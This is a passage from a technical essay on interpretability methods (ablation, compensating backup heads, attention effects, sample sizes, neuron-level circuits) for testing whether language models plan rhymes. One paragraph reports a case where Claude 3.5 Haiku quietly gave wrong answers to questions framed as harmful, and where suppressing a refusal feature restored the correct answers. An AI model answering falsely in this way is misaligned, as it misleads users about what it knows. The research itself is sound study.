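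Researchers can look for the missing features in a group by collecting several poems in which the model ends a line with "rabbit" and comparing the features active at each newline. A feature that is inactive in one poem may represent the word in another.

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that a model switches off when it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. They found these features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". A model might similarly prepare for a rhyme by switching off features for words that would lead away from it. Ablation cannot reveal this, because those features are already at zero, but switching them back on might.

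### When other components compensate

Even if researchers remove the right features, the rest of the model may make up for the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. When they ablated one component, later components changed what they did, and part of the original behaviour survived.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using the sentence about Mary and John described earlier. Three attention heads normally help the model write "Mary". The logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

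A backup head of this kind is hard to find in an intact model. If it has no effect until the main heads fail, it looks the same as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of removing a candidate u grows once a known set S is gone:

growth(u) = effect of removing u without S − effect of removing u with S in place

This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method doesn't just detect heads that react to any disturbance.

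Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that components switch on to repair damage. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed that signal gradually and measured how much other directions in the model contributed to the right answer:

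E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal matches the opposite answer. "Own" is the direction's contribution at λ = 0. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight: it works against the signal, so it supports the right answer more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 directions tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 strengthened the signal, and 13 showed no reliable relationship.

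The two accounts are partly compatible. If "own" is 1 and γ is −1, a direction contributes 0 in the normal model and 1 once the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup even though its response is linear throughout. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on the names task, and seven of the ten heads they could reach behaved as counterweights.

Testing an intervention at several strengths would help to distinguish a counterweight from a backup with a threshold. A counterweight reduces an effect in proportion, so a weak effect should remain unless the counterweights cancel it exactly. A backup with a threshold could hide a small change completely and then fail under a larger one. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond λ = −1, which may be one reason researchers often need negative multiples to change a model's output.

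A model can also compensate for a component that is impaired but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports this in Pythia-410M, where researchers stored the weights of some heads with too little precision, leaving those heads active but less accurate. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and the rest came from heads that had been suppressing the answer and from the rescaling of the model's vectors.

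All these experiments concern a single prediction. A model that writes a whole line has more chances to recover, because it can attend to the first line each time it predicts a token. If researchers suppress "rabbit" at the newline, Haiku could in principle select it again just before the end of the line, based on the sound of "grab it". To test this, researchers could suppress the planned words and measure how much more the line depends on each attention head that attends to the first line.

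### Routes around the newline

If attention already carries the rhyme directly from the first line to the second, changing the features at the newline has almost no effect, as in Qwen3 32B. The model doesn't have to repair anything, and the lack of effect doesn't show that it had no access to the rhyme.

A position sweep changes one position at a time, so it can miss both routes when both carry the rhyme. Researchers can block the two routes together, as *What's the plan?* did in Gemma 3 27B, and compare the joint effect with the separate ones. Suppose a model keeps its rhyme in 90% of lines, and this falls to 87% without the newline, 85% without the last word and 20% without both. The separate losses are 3 and 5 percentage points, but the joint loss is 70, so each route can replace the other. Blocking two positions far from the rhyme would show how much of the joint loss comes from general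 disruption.

### Plans that change where the model looks

A plan might direct attention to the right place at the right time without storing the planned word. The "near end of line" features in Qwen-3 seem to do this. Freezing the attention patterns blocks this kind of effect completely.

Each attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. The higher their dot product, the more attention the earlier position gets. Suppose a head looks at ten positions with equal scores, so the last word of the first line gets 10% of its attention. If a feature raises that word's score by 3, its share becomes

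e³ / (e³ + 9) = 69%

The head now copies nearly seven times as much information about the rhyme. If the researchers froze attention, the share would stay at 10% no matter how strongly they boosted the feature.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their graphs essentially useless. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, but the graph showed only that the model had copied the letter "B" from the right option, not how it had selected that option.

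Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where attention was the main mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them when the prompt suggested the user would use the answer to do harm. Features for harm on the key side combined with a refusal feature on the query side to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. If attention had been frozen, the same intervention could not have restored the answers by increasing attention to the correct option.

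Tracing such effects is difficult because each one involves a pair of features. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trained separate transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2, with about 10 to 20 active features per token on each side. With 20 on each side, a single head has 400 feature pairs for one pair of positions. The method can still show which pairs make a head attend to a particular word, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

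For planning, the simplest check is to run each intervention twice, once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. The difference between the two results is the effect that depends on changes in attention. This check matters most when the line's wording is fixed and researchers measure only the last word, because the attention patterns then stay frozen all the way to that word.

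### How many lines does a small effect need?

Suppose an intervention redirects 2% of lines to a new rhyme, and the model never uses that rhyme otherwise. The chance of seeing at least one redirected line in n samples is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Lines sampled | Chance of at least one redirect | Highest rate still plausible after none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 60 | 70% | 4.9% |
| 149 | 95% | 2.0% |
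| 400 | over 99.9% | 0.7% |

The last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Finding no redirects in 20 lines is therefore compatible with an effect on one line in eight.

A single redirected line is convincing only if we already know that such lines never occur without the intervention. Usually researchers have to estimate how often they occur from an equal number of lines generated without it. If that sample contains no such lines, the steered sample needs about six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. If the intervention truly redirects 2% of lines, researchers need about 400 lines in each condition to have an 80% chance of getting at least six.

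An effect of the same size is much harder to detect when the baseline is higher. In one of Jacopin's experiments, about 3% of lines had the target rhyme without steering. Detecting an increase of 2 percentage points, to 5%, would take about 1,500 lines in each condition.

These numbers also assume that the lines are independent. Lines from the same prompt tend to be alike, which reduces the effective sample by a factor of

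1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of lines per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With 60 lines per prompt and a correlation of only .05, the factor is about 4, so 400 lines are worth about 100 independent ones. It is better to sample a few lines from many poems than many lines from a few.

### Are neurons a better unit?

Most of these problems would be easier to handle if researchers could study the model's neurons instead of a learned dictionary of features. Neurons account for the whole output of the model's MLPs, so there is no reconstruction error. This is practical only if a manageable number of neurons can explain a behaviour.

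In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their influence on this choice, kept the most influential and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated it. Sparse autoencoder features required a similar number of units.

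Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output vector, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimate of influence closed the remaining gap. However, the subject comes before the verb in these sentences, so the model has nothing to plan.

Cammarata argues that researchers should study networks directly, and that neurons which seem to mix unrelated meanings have usually grown from one meaning into neighbouring ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Another, for the *Titanic*, seemed to have unrelated roles, but it was often detecting that "boat" came next. The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The same mistake could hide a planning feature, since its meaning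 depends on text the model has yet to write.

The evidence on how many neurons matter is mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But that loss is averaged over every token, and a couplet has only one rhyming word per line, so a model could lose its ability to plan rhymes with hardly any effect on the average. According to inneratom-ai, larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

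Changing neurons doesn't solve the problem of split concepts either. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A planned "rabbit" might be spread across many neurons in the same way. One neuron they describe adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper, but the automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". They identify such roles by using the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to see what a neuron contributes.

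Unlike a decoder scan, that lens accounts for effects on later positions, so researchers could use it to find neurons at the newline that make "rabbit" more likely several tokens later. They could then change those neurons and let the model write the line. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but it does not test rhymes.

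Neuron-level tests would also take less compute to extend to new models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus away from breaking models down completely into components. Outside researchers may therefore not be able to rely on the team for new dictionaries.

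Searching the MLP neurons would still leave out attention. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the neurons to be free of superposition but thinks the residual stream probably isn't. In Gemma 3 27B, attention writes the rhyme into the residual stream at the newline, so a search of the MLP neurons there could miss it, just as a transcoder would.

A sensible first test would use a plan that researchers have already found. Hanna and Ameisen showed that "accountant" features in Qwen-3 14B help the model choose "an". If changing a small set of neurons also affects that choice, a null result from the same method on couplets would be much stronger evidence that the model has no plan in its MLPs. Otherwise, failing to find a plan for "rabbit" would be only weak evidence that there isn't one.
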